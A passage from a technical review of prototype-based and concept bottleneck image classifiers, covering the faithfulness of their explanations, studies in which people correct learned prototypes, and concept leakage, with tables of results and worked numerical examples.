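Their second test used a change that can easily happen by accident. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people hardly see. The models were right on 80% to 82% of test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but on only 45% to 50% of uncompressed ones. If accuracy on the other 100 species stayed near 80%, accuracy on the species with compressed training photographs must have fallen to between 10% and 20%. Similarity scores also dropped sharply in the examples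 they show. The prototypes had learned to respond partly to compression, but their pictures still showed only parts of birds.

Changing the training reduces both problems. After training on deliberately altered images, the noise attack worked on only 34% and 27% of photographs, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points, to 56% and 59%. Compressing a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species, made the scores steadier, though not completely steady, and lowered accuracy by at most two points.

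### Does the highlighted region drive the score?

Even when the photograph is unaltered, ProtoPNet may highlight the wrong part of it. It makes the highlight by enlarging its map of scores, which assumes that the score in the top-left cell depends on the top-left corner of the photograph. But each layer of the encoder mixes neighbouring positions, so after many layers a single cell can depend on the whole image.

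In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove with a tiny example that the enlarged map can point to the wrong place. Only the top-left pixel of their 3-by-3 image is bright. The first layer shifts everything one step down and to the right, so the bright value lands in the centre. The second layer shifts everything again and keeps only every other position, which leaves a 2-by-2 map with a bright cell at the bottom right. Enlarging this map highlights the bottom-right corner of the image, though only the top-left corner had any effect.

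In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) measured this error in trained models by gradually masking the highlighted pixels, up to 2% of the image. If the model responds to those pixels, the similarity score should fall sharply. They compared enlarged maps with Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), which traces a score back through the encoder's layers to the pixels. The table shows how much of the score remained, on average, as they masked test photographs.

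| Model | Photographs | Enlarged map | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | Birds, uncropped | 95% | 65% |
| ProtoTree | Cars | 91% | 71% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds, cropped | 71% | 61% |
| ProtoPNet | Cars | 88% | 68% |

In the ProtoTree for birds, masking the region that the model displays barely changed the score. ProtoPNet did better on birds, probably because the images were cropped. When a bird fills the picture, even a badly placed highlight is likely to land on it.

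Enlarged maps can also make a model look more biased than it is. They located 35.4% of the ProtoTree's prototypes almost entirely on the background, while PRP located only one (0.5%) there. ProtoTree draws its pictures with enlarged maps, which casts doubt on examples such as the green leaf that seemed to distinguish the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern. That prototype may have been responding to the bird beside the leaf.

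Wolf and colleagues address the problem with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose a photograph has two regions, a head and a branch. Its distance from a prototype is 1.0 with both regions hidden, 0.4 with only the head visible, 0.8 with only the branch visible, and 0 with both visible. Revealing the head lowers the distance by 0.6 if the branch is still hidden and by 0.8 if the branch is already visible, so the head's share is the average, 0.7. The branch's share is the average of 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.3, and the two shares add up to the total change of 1.0.

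The exact calculation would take far too long for a real photograph, so Wolf and colleagues approximated it. They then removed the top-ranked pixels from the photographs that the prototypes came from, which increased the distance over a thousand times more than removing the pixels that ProtoPNet's own maps ranked highest. Xu-Darme and colleagues found a much smaller gap for ProtoPNet using different models and a different measure, so it is clearer that the maps are inaccurate than how inaccurate they are.

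The more accurate maps are harder to read. In them, most bird prototypes covered the head and body, along with large parts of the background. The small, neat patch in a ProtoPNet explanation may reflect the drawing method more than what the prototype responds to.

### Does a prototype always match the same part?

A correct highlight would still mislead people if the prototype matched a head in one photograph and a foot in the next. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, tested for this using the body parts marked in CUB. They drew a 72-by-72-pixel box around the prototype's best match in each test photograph of its species and noted which marked parts fell inside. A prototype counts as consistent if the same part is in the box in at least 80% of these photographs, and the consistency score is the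 share of prototypes that pass. The stability score is the share of photographs in which the box still contains the same parts after the researchers add random noise to the image.

| Model | Consistency, five encoders | Stability, five encoders |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% |
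| Huang and colleagues' model | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% |

By this measure, between 68% and 85% of ProtoPNet's prototypes are inconsistent. Some may only appear inconsistent, because the box is centred on the peak of an enlarged map, and that peak can be in the wrong place. But the test is also lenient, because the box covers about a tenth of a standard 224-pixel image and can contain several parts at once. A prototype that always matches the head also passes, whether it responds to the head's shape, its colour or traces of compression.

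Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the links between prototypes and other species, which discourage a Chipping Sparrow's wing prototype from matching a Field Sparrow's almost identical wing. Their model therefore counts each prototype only towards its own species. Early layers of an encoder preserve information about position better than late ones, so the model is also trained with an alignment loss. For every pair of positions, this loss compares the similarity of their vectors in an early layer with their similarity in the last layer, and penalises differences above 0.1.

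With one encoder, the first change raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%, and the alignment loss raised it further to 70.6%. The largest gain, from 15.1% for the original ProtoPNet to 52.9%, had already come from simpler changes, such as a different similarity formula and a penalty on prototypes that duplicate each other. Accuracy also rose across all these changes, from 79.2% to 84.0%.

Consistency also does not require training the encoder and the prototypes together. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) adds prototypes to already trained networks, as PW-Net does, and reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points higher than earlier models across four encoders. However, its prototypes are learned.

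Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) found less encouraging results in a broader comparison, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. They trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same encoder on four image collections and applied 22 measures, 13 of them new. On the bird photographs, all three models scored low on a variant of Huang and colleagues' consistency measure, with PIP-Net slightly ahead. People could often guess what a prototype represented from a single photograph, but the guess tended to fail when they checked it against the closest training image.

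PIP-Net's consistency was notably lower than the purity its designers reported. Purity measures whether a prototype's ten closest training patches show the same body part, while consistency covers the whole test set. A prototype's ten best matches can therefore all show the same part even if it matches other parts elsewhere.

One proposed remedy, which Schlinge and colleagues credit to Ma and colleagues, is to show several training patches for each prototype instead of one. If one patch shows a blue wing and another a blue tail, people can infer that colour matters, and if the patches have nothing in common, they can see that the prototype needs correcting. But a display of only the closest patches would miss the weaker matches, just as purity does.

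PIP-Net held up best when Schlinge and colleagues altered the brightness, contrast and colours of the photographs and also added noise, blur and compression. This is unsurprising, since PIP-Net learns its prototypes by matching altered versions of the same photograph. Such training helps a prototype find the same place in a slightly changed image, but it evidently does much less to help it find the same body part in a photograph of another bird.

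Two other fixes also had disappointing results. ProtoPNet automatically removes background prototypes, which deleted about 108 of 2,000 on the bird data, but the remaining ones overlapped with the background about as much as before. Schlinge and colleagues made their highlights with PRP and tested them by adding noise everywhere outside them, which should hardly change the scores if a highlight is complete. PRP did well on PIP-Net but less well on the other two models, whose prototypes tend to respond to broad, overlapping areas, so better highlighting helps most when prototypes are already well separated.

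All three models were roughly 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate in this study than in their original papers. PIP-Net also used a 7 by 7 grid of patches instead of its usual 28 by 28, which may have made its prototypes less precise. The results therefore show how the designs perform under ordinary, imperfect training, and probably understate PIP-Net's best performance.

### Are the top prototypes enough to explain a prediction?

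Most displays show only a few prototypes, but the model's calculation uses many more. For an average bird photograph, Schlinge and colleagues found that 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes scored more than a tenth of the top score. The same was true of 168 of ProtoPool's 205 prototypes and 68 of the 858 that PIP-Net used.

Soria and colleagues worked out how many prototypes a display must include to guarantee the prediction. If the display lists the top prototypes with their scores, no unlisted prototype can score higher than the lowest one listed. Their algorithm gives the unlisted prototypes whatever scores within that limit would most help a rival class. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list is sufficient. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the next prototype and repeats the test.

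In their penguin example, the royal penguin's beak scores 8. If it is the only prototype listed, the other four could score anything from 0 to 8, and in the worst case the emperor penguin wins by 216 to 120. The next prototype, the emperor's neck patch, scores 3. If it is listed too, the other three can score at most 3, and the royal penguin wins even in the worst case, by 95 to 81. The neck patch is evidence for the losing class, but people need to know its score because it limits the scores of the other three.

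Real models need much longer lists. To guarantee its prediction, a ProtoPNet needed an average of 239 prototypes for a bird, 25 for a car and 9 for a handwritten digit. Ten prototypes were enough on average for only one of seven image collections, the digits, so the usual list of ten rarely guarantees the prediction.

This standard is demanding because the worst case may combine scores that no real photograph could produce. Soria and colleagues use geometry to rule out some of these combinations, since a patch's distance from one prototype limits its possible distances from many others. If a patch is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from B. For correct predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced the average explanation from 36.9 prototypes to 6.6 comparisons between a patch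 and a prototype.

For correctly classified birds, the explanation still needed 671 comparisons, more than anyone would read. For misclassified birds it needed all 98,000, so a very long explanation might be a sign that the prediction is wrong. Even a short formal explanation guarantees only that certain scores suffice for the prediction, not that the scores mean what the pictures suggest.

*Tell me why* (2025) proposes a simpler measure, the fraction of the total prediction that the displayed prototypes account for. In the penguin example, the royal beak contributes 80 of the royal penguin's 115 points, or about 70%. People can see from this fraction how much of the total the display leaves out, but not whether the missing part could change the answer.

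### A bird classifier with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, went further and replaced the prototypes themselves. They trained ProtoViT to recognise the 200 bird species, then searched photographs of cars for the patches whose vectors were closest to the model's 2,000 prototypes. They substituted those vectors for the prototypes and retrained the output weights to make up for the small differences. They did the same with photographs of 13 bird species outside the 200.

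| Encoder | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the best encoder, replacing every bird prototype with part of a car lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and made the explanations absurd. One model recognised a Least Auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches seemed to depend on colour, with blue feathers matching blue paint.

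Yet these models are faithful by construction, and every prototype is the vector of a real patch. Neither property ensures that a prototype's picture makes sense to people.

The search picked each car patch because the encoder gives it nearly the same vector as the prototype it replaced, so the model probably still responds to much the same features of birds as before. The experiment therefore does not show that the model confuses birds with cars. Perhaps the eye and the headlight are both round and shiny, but nobody can tell from the headlight which shared feature raises the score. A picture of another bird's eye would not show this either, though few people would ask because it would look natural.

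Retraining the output weights may also have helped. A position can be worked out from its distances to enough reference points, whatever those points are. A bird image's similarities to 2,000 car patches may therefore reveal enough about its position in the encoder's space for the retrained weights to identify the species, even if none of the patches is meaningful for birds. Repeating the experiment with random vectors would show how much the choice of patches matters.

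The prototypes from other bird species may be the greater practical concern, because only an expert would notice that a wing came from a species outside the model's classes, whereas anyone would notice a headlight in a bird classifier. With two of the three encoders, these prototypes lower accuracy by less than two points.

Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models, which compute their output from concepts that people have named and labelled, because this attack can't replace a labelled concept. They did not test such models, and the concept scores can carry hidden information. PIP-Net is also immune to this attack, since it stores no prototype vectors to replace.

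### What the tests mean for prototypes that people choose

All of these experiments used learned prototypes in image classifiers, and none tested human-specified ones. Baniecki and Biecek came closest by choosing which photographs the prototypes could come from, but an algorithm picked the patches. Huang and colleagues complain that many researchers have applied ProtoPNet's approach to other fields with only qualitative analysis, and they cite PW-Net as the example from deep reinforcement learning.

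The problem in the car experiment could also arise in PW-Net. When a person picks a frame of a left turn as a prototype, the model uses only the frame's vector, and a frame that looks completely different to people could have nearly the same vector. The transformation network can also adapt to the chosen frame, much as the output weights adapted to the car patches. A person can therefore choose a sensible picture while the model responds to something else, and good driving would not reveal the mismatch. PW-Net has far fewer prototypes than ProtoViT and its output weights are fixed, which gives training less freedom to produce such a mismatch, but only tests on trained wrappers can show whether it happens.

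Some of the tests would be easy to adapt:

- **Replacing prototypes:** Researchers could swap the "left turn" frame for an unrelated one, retrain the transformation networks and check whether the car drives worse.
- **Changing the input:** At the solar power station, the inputs are named quantities. Researchers could raise the electricity price while keeping solar output and battery level the same, and see whether the "charge" score falls as a person would expect.
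- **Consistency:** People could look through the recorded scenes that score highest for "brake" and note whether they all show a bend or whether some show obstacles.

Masking a highlighted region makes less sense for PW-Net, because each prototype is a whole state. An agent with four prototypes would trivially pass the formal test of sufficiency, because a display can show all four scores.

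## Does it help to have people correct learned prototypes?

Correcting learned prototypes usually moves them onto parts of the image that people consider relevant, and sometimes makes the model more accurate. The clearest gains come from models that had learned to rely on something irrelevant in their training images, such as a coloured square. It is less clear whether the corrected prototypes mean what people think they mean, because most studies checked only which parts of the image were highlighted.

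Xiong and colleagues designed the power station's prototypes by hand, partly because involving people in the learning loop "can be beneficial". For this claim they cite *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ProtoPDebug, a method for correcting a ProtoPNet. With ProtoPDebug, the model learns its own prototypes, people point out the bad ones, and the model trains again. This is a different practice from designing prototypes by hand before training.

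People know more when they correct a prototype than when they choose one in advance. Someone who picks a "charge" state before training can't see which other states the trained model will treat as similar, while a person correcting a learned prototype looks at several images that match it and may notice that they all show the sea. ProtoPDebug's results are therefore weak evidence that hand-picked prototypes are better, but a stronger reason to have people check which states a trained PW-Net treats as similar to the ones they picked.

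### Editing prototypes directly

In 2015, an interactive version of the Bayesian Case Model let people change a group's prototype and its important features. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, brought such editing to a neural network. Their model, ProSeNet, classifies sequences such as restaurant reviews and heartbeats. People can create, revise or delete its prototypes, so they can both choose prototypes and correct learned ones. During retraining, the model keeps each prototype's text fixed and recomputes that prototype's vector as the encoder changes.

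To test the prototypes, the researchers showed crowd workers a review and three prototypes, one of which was the model's closest match. The workers picked the prototype with the most similar sentiment, or none. The model's match agreed with their most popular answer 61.8% of the time. After examining the disagreements, the researchers removed 5 of the 80 prototypes because the reviews near them had mixed sentiments, and replaced 13 that were poor examples with better ones.

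In a second round, the model's match was right 68.2% of the time, and its accuracy at classifying reviews rose by 0.1 points. But only about 61 of the 70 questions had a usable answer, so the improvement in matching amounts to about four questions and could be due to chance. Individual workers also agreed with the majority slightly more often in the second round, so the questions may have become easier.

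### Marking the relevant pixels

IAIA-BL, a 2021 model that classifies masses in mammograms (breast X-rays), learns from images in which experts have marked the relevant pixels. According to Bontempelli and colleagues, training penalises scores outside the marked area for prototypes of the image's own class, and scores anywhere in the image for prototypes of other classes.

Suppose a prototype scores 3 on a mass, 4 on some text in the corner of the X-ray and 0 elsewhere. If the prototype belongs to the same class as the X-ray, the penalty is 4, because only the text lies outside the marked area. If it belongs to another class, both scores count and the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

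Marking pixels is slow, and each set of marks applies to a single image. For example, marks that exclude the text in one X-ray don't show where the text is in another.

### Telling the model what to forget

ProtoPDebug asks people to judge prototypes instead of pixels. Each round has four steps:

1. People look at the training images that best match each prototype, with the matching region highlighted.
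2. If a highlight covers something irrelevant, the program cuts out the region that contains 95% of the prototype's activation.
3. The encoder turns the cut-out into a vector, which joins a list of forbidden patches for one class or for all classes. People can also put good patches on a list to keep.
4. The model trains again with two terms added to ProtoPNet's loss.

The first new term is

forgetting loss = average over classes of [highest similarity between any prototype of the class and any of its forbidden patches]

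If the squared distance between a gull prototype and a forbidden patch of sea is 0.1, their similarity is 2.40. Training can increase the squared distance to 4, which reduces the similarity to 0.22. Forbidding one patch therefore penalizes every similar prototype, including any the model might learn later.

The second term rewards similarity to the patches on the keep list by raising, for each class, the lowest similarity between any prototype and any of those patches. If a person approves both a head and a wing, the lowest similarity may well be between the head prototype and the wing patch. Training would then pull those two together, which could make a good prototype inconsistent.

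*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* compares ProtoPDebug with IAIA-BL on five bird species. The researchers put coloured squares on the training photographs of three species but not on the test photographs. With a single marked example per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a ProtoPNet trained without squares. IAIA-BL did not reach that level even with marks on every training image. However, ProtoPDebug's designers ran the comparison, and they kept IAIA-BL's original penalty strength after other values gave inconsistent results.

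In another test of ProtoPDebug, laypeople gave the feedback on five bird species for which ProtoPNet relied heavily on the background. In each round, ten new participants judged whether each highlighted patch showed part of the bird or only background, and a patch counted as background if 80% of them said so. Participants took six seconds per image on average and agreed 96% of the time. After the first correction, the model stopped using some branches and sky but started using the sea for another species. After two rounds of feedback, participants accepted all the prototypes.

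This took little work because the model had only ten prototypes. With five images per prototype, one participant needs about five minutes per round. At the same speed, checking the 2,000 prototypes of a full ProtoPNet would take almost 17 hours per participant.

### Removing or replacing prototypes

The simplest correction is to switch off a bad prototype. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* describes doing this by hand in models that detect fractures and skin cancer. Unwanted text in an X-ray, for example, can become a prototype.

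*But that's not why* (Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues, 2022) compared switching prototypes off with replacing them. In a ProtoPNet trained on the CUB bird photographs, on average 206 of the 2,000 prototypes came from patches that did not overlap the bird. Removing these and retraining the output weights hardly changed accuracy.

To replace rejected prototypes instead, they turned each one into an "antitype", a fixed vector that pushes prototypes away during further training. After the first round, between 38 and 77 prototypes were still on the background, all on different patches from before. After five rounds, no prototypes remained on the background. The method also improved many prototypes that had only partly overlapped the bird.

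In this experiment, a program rejected prototypes by checking them against CUB's outlines of the birds, and no people took part. Gerstenberger and colleagues estimate that a user would need about 350 clicks, but this seems to count only rejections. The user would also have to look at the 2,000 prototypes in each of the five rounds to find the bad ones.

### Rating prototypes from 1 to 5

*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) reduces this work by training a second network, the reward model, to predict people's ratings. Crowd workers rated 700 highlighted images from 1 to 5, with six raters per image. A highlight almost entirely on the bird got a 5 and one entirely off it got a 1, and raters could adjust some scores by a point depending on how characteristic the body part was.

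The reward model learned from 500 of these images. Pairing them up gave about 49,000 comparisons, and the model learned to give the better-rated image of each pair the higher reward. If two images have rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

With rewards of 0.90 and 0.13, this is 0.68. On new pairs, the reward model ranked the images as people did 90% of the time. The method, called R3, then corrects the prototypes in three steps:

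- **Reweighing** moves mediocre prototypes towards well-rated patches. Each image adds reward ÷ (100·d² + 1) to a total that training maximises, where d² is the squared distance to the image's closest patch. Reducing d² from 0.01 to 0 adds 0.45 if the reward is 0.90, but only 0.065 if it is 0.13.
- **Reselection** replaces very poor or duplicate prototypes, trying random patches from the same class until one has a high enough average reward.
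- **Retraining** adjusts the rest of the model to the new prototypes. Without this step, accuracy fell to between 50% and 63%.

*Improving Prototypical Part Networks with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Netzorg, Li and Yu, 2023), an earlier version of this work, reports that the first two steps, reweighing and reselection, changed at most 28% of a model's prototypes.

Each rating covers a single image, so a prototype that matches a head in one photograph and a wing in another can still get the top rating for both. The final models also still contained some duplicate prototypes.

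### Splitting a prototype in two

*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a method that deals with an inconsistent prototype in a PIP-Net by splitting it into two. In PIP-Net, a kernel (a small set of weights) computes each prototype's value for a patch, and the values of all prototypes for that patch sum to 1.

Suppose a prototype responds to both heads and wings, with a value of 0.9 on a typical head patch. The split works as follows.

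To copy a prototype, the program duplicates its kernel and output weights. The two identical prototypes split the score for the same patch, so each gets a value of about 0.47. Together they contribute 0.95 times the old output weight, compared with 0.9 times for the original alone, so the model's predictions hardly change.

A person sorts the prototype's best-matching patches into "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something Else". For example, heads might be A and wings B. The program adds a reference set of patches that strongly match other prototypes.

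**Separate training.** Everything except the two kernels stays fixed. If p₁ and p₂ are the values of the original and the copy, the loss for a patch is

- −log(p₁) if the patch shows concept A
- −log(p₂) if it shows concept B
- 2 × [max(0, −log(1 − p₁) − 0.1) + max(0, −log(1 − p₂) − 0.1)] if it comes from the reference set

For the head patch, the loss starts at −log(0.47), or about 0.75. Raising p₁ to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.11 and leaves at most 0.1 for the copy. The original therefore specialises in heads and the copy in wings. The reference patches stop both from spreading to other features, though values below about 0.095 are not penalised.

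Michalski and colleagues then replaced the copied output weights with random ones and trained them briefly, so that heads and wings could count towards different species.

They tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three image collections. An algorithm first picked the ten prototypes in each collection whose patches fell into the most clearly separate groups.

| Photographs | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Judged more consistent after the split | Agreement between users | Agreement with the algorithm | Average time |
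|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 92% | 6 min 9 s |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 78% | 9 min 45 s |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 54% | 7 min 58 s |

Most participants thought the split had helped, but they were judging the result of their own labels, and the study had no comparison, such as a random split. The agreement figures also raise doubts about how much people added. For birds, the algorithm sorted the patches almost exactly as users did, so it could probably have made the splits alone. For pets, users disagreed so much that there may be no single correct split, which is a better reason to let each person make their own.

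### Choosing among equally accurate models

The corrections described so far all change a single model. Donnelly and colleagues (2025) instead apply Rashomon sets to prototype models. A Rashomon set contains all the models that fit the data about equally well, and people can choose the one whose reasons they find most sensible.

In the example of the bend and the striped kerb, weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) fit the recorded data equally well. A person who knows that kerbs are irrelevant can choose (1, 0) without worsening the fit. If every good model used the kerb, the person would learn that removing it worsens the fit. But changing the weights can't fix an inconsistent prototype, because its score still mixes the same features.

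### Did accuracy and match with human reading both improve?

| Correction | Source of the feedback | Performance | Measure of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug, five bird species | Laypeople | F1 from 0.56 to 0.69 | Highlight on the bird: 68% to 90% |
| ProtoPDebug, chest X-rays | Members of the research lab | F1 from 0.26 to 0.54 | – |
| Removing prototypes | Simulated | 77.8% to 77.6% | – |
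| Replacing prototypes | Simulated | 77.8% to 74.9% | At least 75% on the bird: 1,077 to 1,583 of 2,000 prototypes |
| R3, average of six models | Crowd workers, through a reward model | 78.4% to 79.6% | Highlight on the bird: 73% to 87% |
| YoursProtoP, birds | Algorithm | 84.3% before and after | Purity: 0.84 to 0.90 |

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's images that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. The X-ray task was to recognise COVID-19.

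Correction improved every measure of match but did not always improve accuracy. One likely reason is the choice of test images. A model that no longer uses coloured squares should do better on photographs without squares. But in ordinary CUB photographs, terns still fly over water, so a model that does not use the water loses a useful clue. This may explain why replacing background prototypes lowered accuracy by about three points. Accuracy on such photographs is therefore a poor test of whether a correction was right.

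R3 nevertheless raised accuracy on ordinary photographs in five of six models. Li, Netzorg and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability do not conflict in the long run. But they compare the corrected models with the same models before correction, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

The algorithm made the splits in the YoursProtoP row, so that row does not measure human correction. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial bird images, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

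The improvements in match are also less informative than they look. For ProtoPDebug, R3 and the replacement method, match means that the highlight lies on the bird, and all three draw the highlight by enlarging the map of scores. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that such maps often highlight the wrong place, so people may reject a prototype that responds to the bird. The same maps are then used to judge whether the correction worked.

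Even if the highlight falls accurately on the bird, the model could still be using the background, because the vector for a bird's head can contain information about the water around it. The test photographs are good evidence that the correction worked for the coloured squares, because the corrected model matched one trained without them. Changing the backgrounds of other test photographs would be a similar check.

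### Can people enforce a wrong belief?

None of these methods can detect when a person's judgement is mistaken. Bontempelli and colleagues warn that malicious users could corrupt a model, and recommend giving access only to trusted users. Trusted users can still make mistakes, though, and no experiment covered here tested the effect of deliberately giving a model wrong feedback.

The question people are asked can also reflect the researchers' own assumptions. ProtoPDebug's participants decided only whether a patch showed bird or background. The researchers had already decided that background should not count, although birdwatchers do use habitat to identify birds. Bontempelli and colleagues recognise that context can matter, and let users forbid snow for the class "wolf" but keep it for "winter".

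People may also reject useful features because they don't recognise them. Li, Netzorg and colleagues note that a prototype may respond to texture or contrast, which help the model but look meaningless to a person. A reward model trained on people's ratings of 500 images would spread this mistake to thousands of prototypes.

Choosing from a Rashomon set limits the damage a bad choice can do, because every model in the set fits the data well. But a good fit doesn't rule out a mistaken belief about features that always occur together. Someone who thinks the kerb matters and the bend does not could choose weights of (0, 1), and the model would fit the recorded drives perfectly. On a bend where the kerb's score dropped from 2 to 0.5, the car would steer only a quarter as hard as it should.

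## What happens when people name the concepts a model must use?

Naming concepts gives people more control over a model's explanations than choosing pictures does, but the concept scores can still carry information unrelated to their names. When a person picks a frame of a left turn for PW-Net, training determines which features of that frame matter. In a concept bottleneck model, people name each concept and label thousands of training examples with it. The model predicts the concepts, then computes its output from those predictions. To match the labels, the score for "black wing" has to be high for many different birds with black wings and low for other birds, which rules out many unintended meanings.

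*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea by showing how to convert an ordinary neural network to use it. The method resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a loss that trains each unit to match its concept's labels. In the paper's experiments, one model predicts the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3, from ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrow joint space, and another predicts the species in the CUB bird photographs from 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

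### Three ways to train

One network predicts the concepts from the image, and a second computes the output from the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train them:

- **Independent:** The second network learns from the true concept labels and never encounters the first network's predictions during training.
- **Sequential:** The first network learns the concepts and stays fixed. The second then learns from its predictions, so it can adapt to typical mistakes.
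- **Joint:** Both networks learn together by minimising output error + λ · concept error, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misclassified | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

Concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, they reduced accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points, and joint training recovered most of the loss.

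Named concepts also made the models less dependent on backgrounds. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Several species share black wings, so the training images show this concept against several backgrounds.

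### Correcting a concept at run time

If a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken a blemish on the X-ray for a bone spur, she can correct the value of the bone spur concept and the model recomputes the grade. Her correction affects only that prediction and needs no retraining, whereas correcting a learned prototype changes the model itself.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the recorded labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were corrected, because its second network had learned from true values. The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species share the same labels.

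Correcting the predicted concepts does not always improve a model's final prediction. In a joint model for X-rays with λ set to only 0.01, replacing them with the true concepts slightly increased the error. The second network had learned to use information in the concept scores other than the named concepts.

### How a correct concept can leak

Leakage is information beyond a concept's meaning that travels through the concept's score and affects the output. Suppose a model must distinguish crows from ravens, and its only concept is "black wing". Both birds have black wings, so the true concept is useless and the model should be right half the time. But the score can be any number between 0 and 1, and training might produce this:

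| Bird | True concept | Score | 10 × score − 8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Crow |
| Raven | 1 | 0.7 | −1 | Raven |
| Raven, after correction | 1 | 1 | 2 | Crow |

Both scores are above 0.5, so the concept predictions are always right. The species predictions are also always right. The stated reason, "it has a black wing", is true of every bird, so it cannot be how the model tells the species apart. If a person corrects a raven's score to 1, the model classifies the bird as a crow.

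Joint training rewards this. With the usual cross-entropy loss, lowering a raven's score from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 0.25 to the concept error. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept error by λ = 0.01 for birds, so this adds only 0.0025 to the total loss. The same change lowers the output error from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.31.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage in models trained to grade knee X-rays using a single concept each. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single concept's score therefore carried much of the information that the other nine concepts would have supplied. Independent and sequential models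 had errors much closer to those obtained from the true concept.

Margeloiu and colleagues also traced bird concepts back to the pixels. The highlights for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg, even with independent training. The researchers acknowledge that the highlighting methods may be partly responsible. The labels may be another cause. Koh and colleagues had assigned attributes to whole species by majority vote, so a bird whose legs are hidden still has a label for leg color, which the model can predict only from the rest of the bird.

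Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that concept scores can also leak information under sequential training. They used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but the model reached 69%. The score for "is a 4" depends on how closely an image resembles a 4, and a 9 may well resemble one more than a 0 does. The first network never learned about odd and even numbers, but the second could still use these differences to tell them apart.

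Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the crow example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" models, which predict the output from the rounded concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about an image. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases, so a model with a long list of concepts can identify a bird even if none of the concepts means anything.

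### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy cannot detect leakage, because in the crow example it is perfect. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead compare how much the score and the true concept reveal about the class:

concept-task leakage = [I(score, class) − I(true concept, class)] ÷ H(class)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity gives about another, and H(class) is the number of bits needed to identify the class. Negative results count as zero. If crows and ravens are equally common, H(class) is 1 bit. The true concept gives 0 bits about the class and the score gives 1, so leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure applies the same idea to pairs of concepts, to detect a "wing" score that also contains information about the beak.

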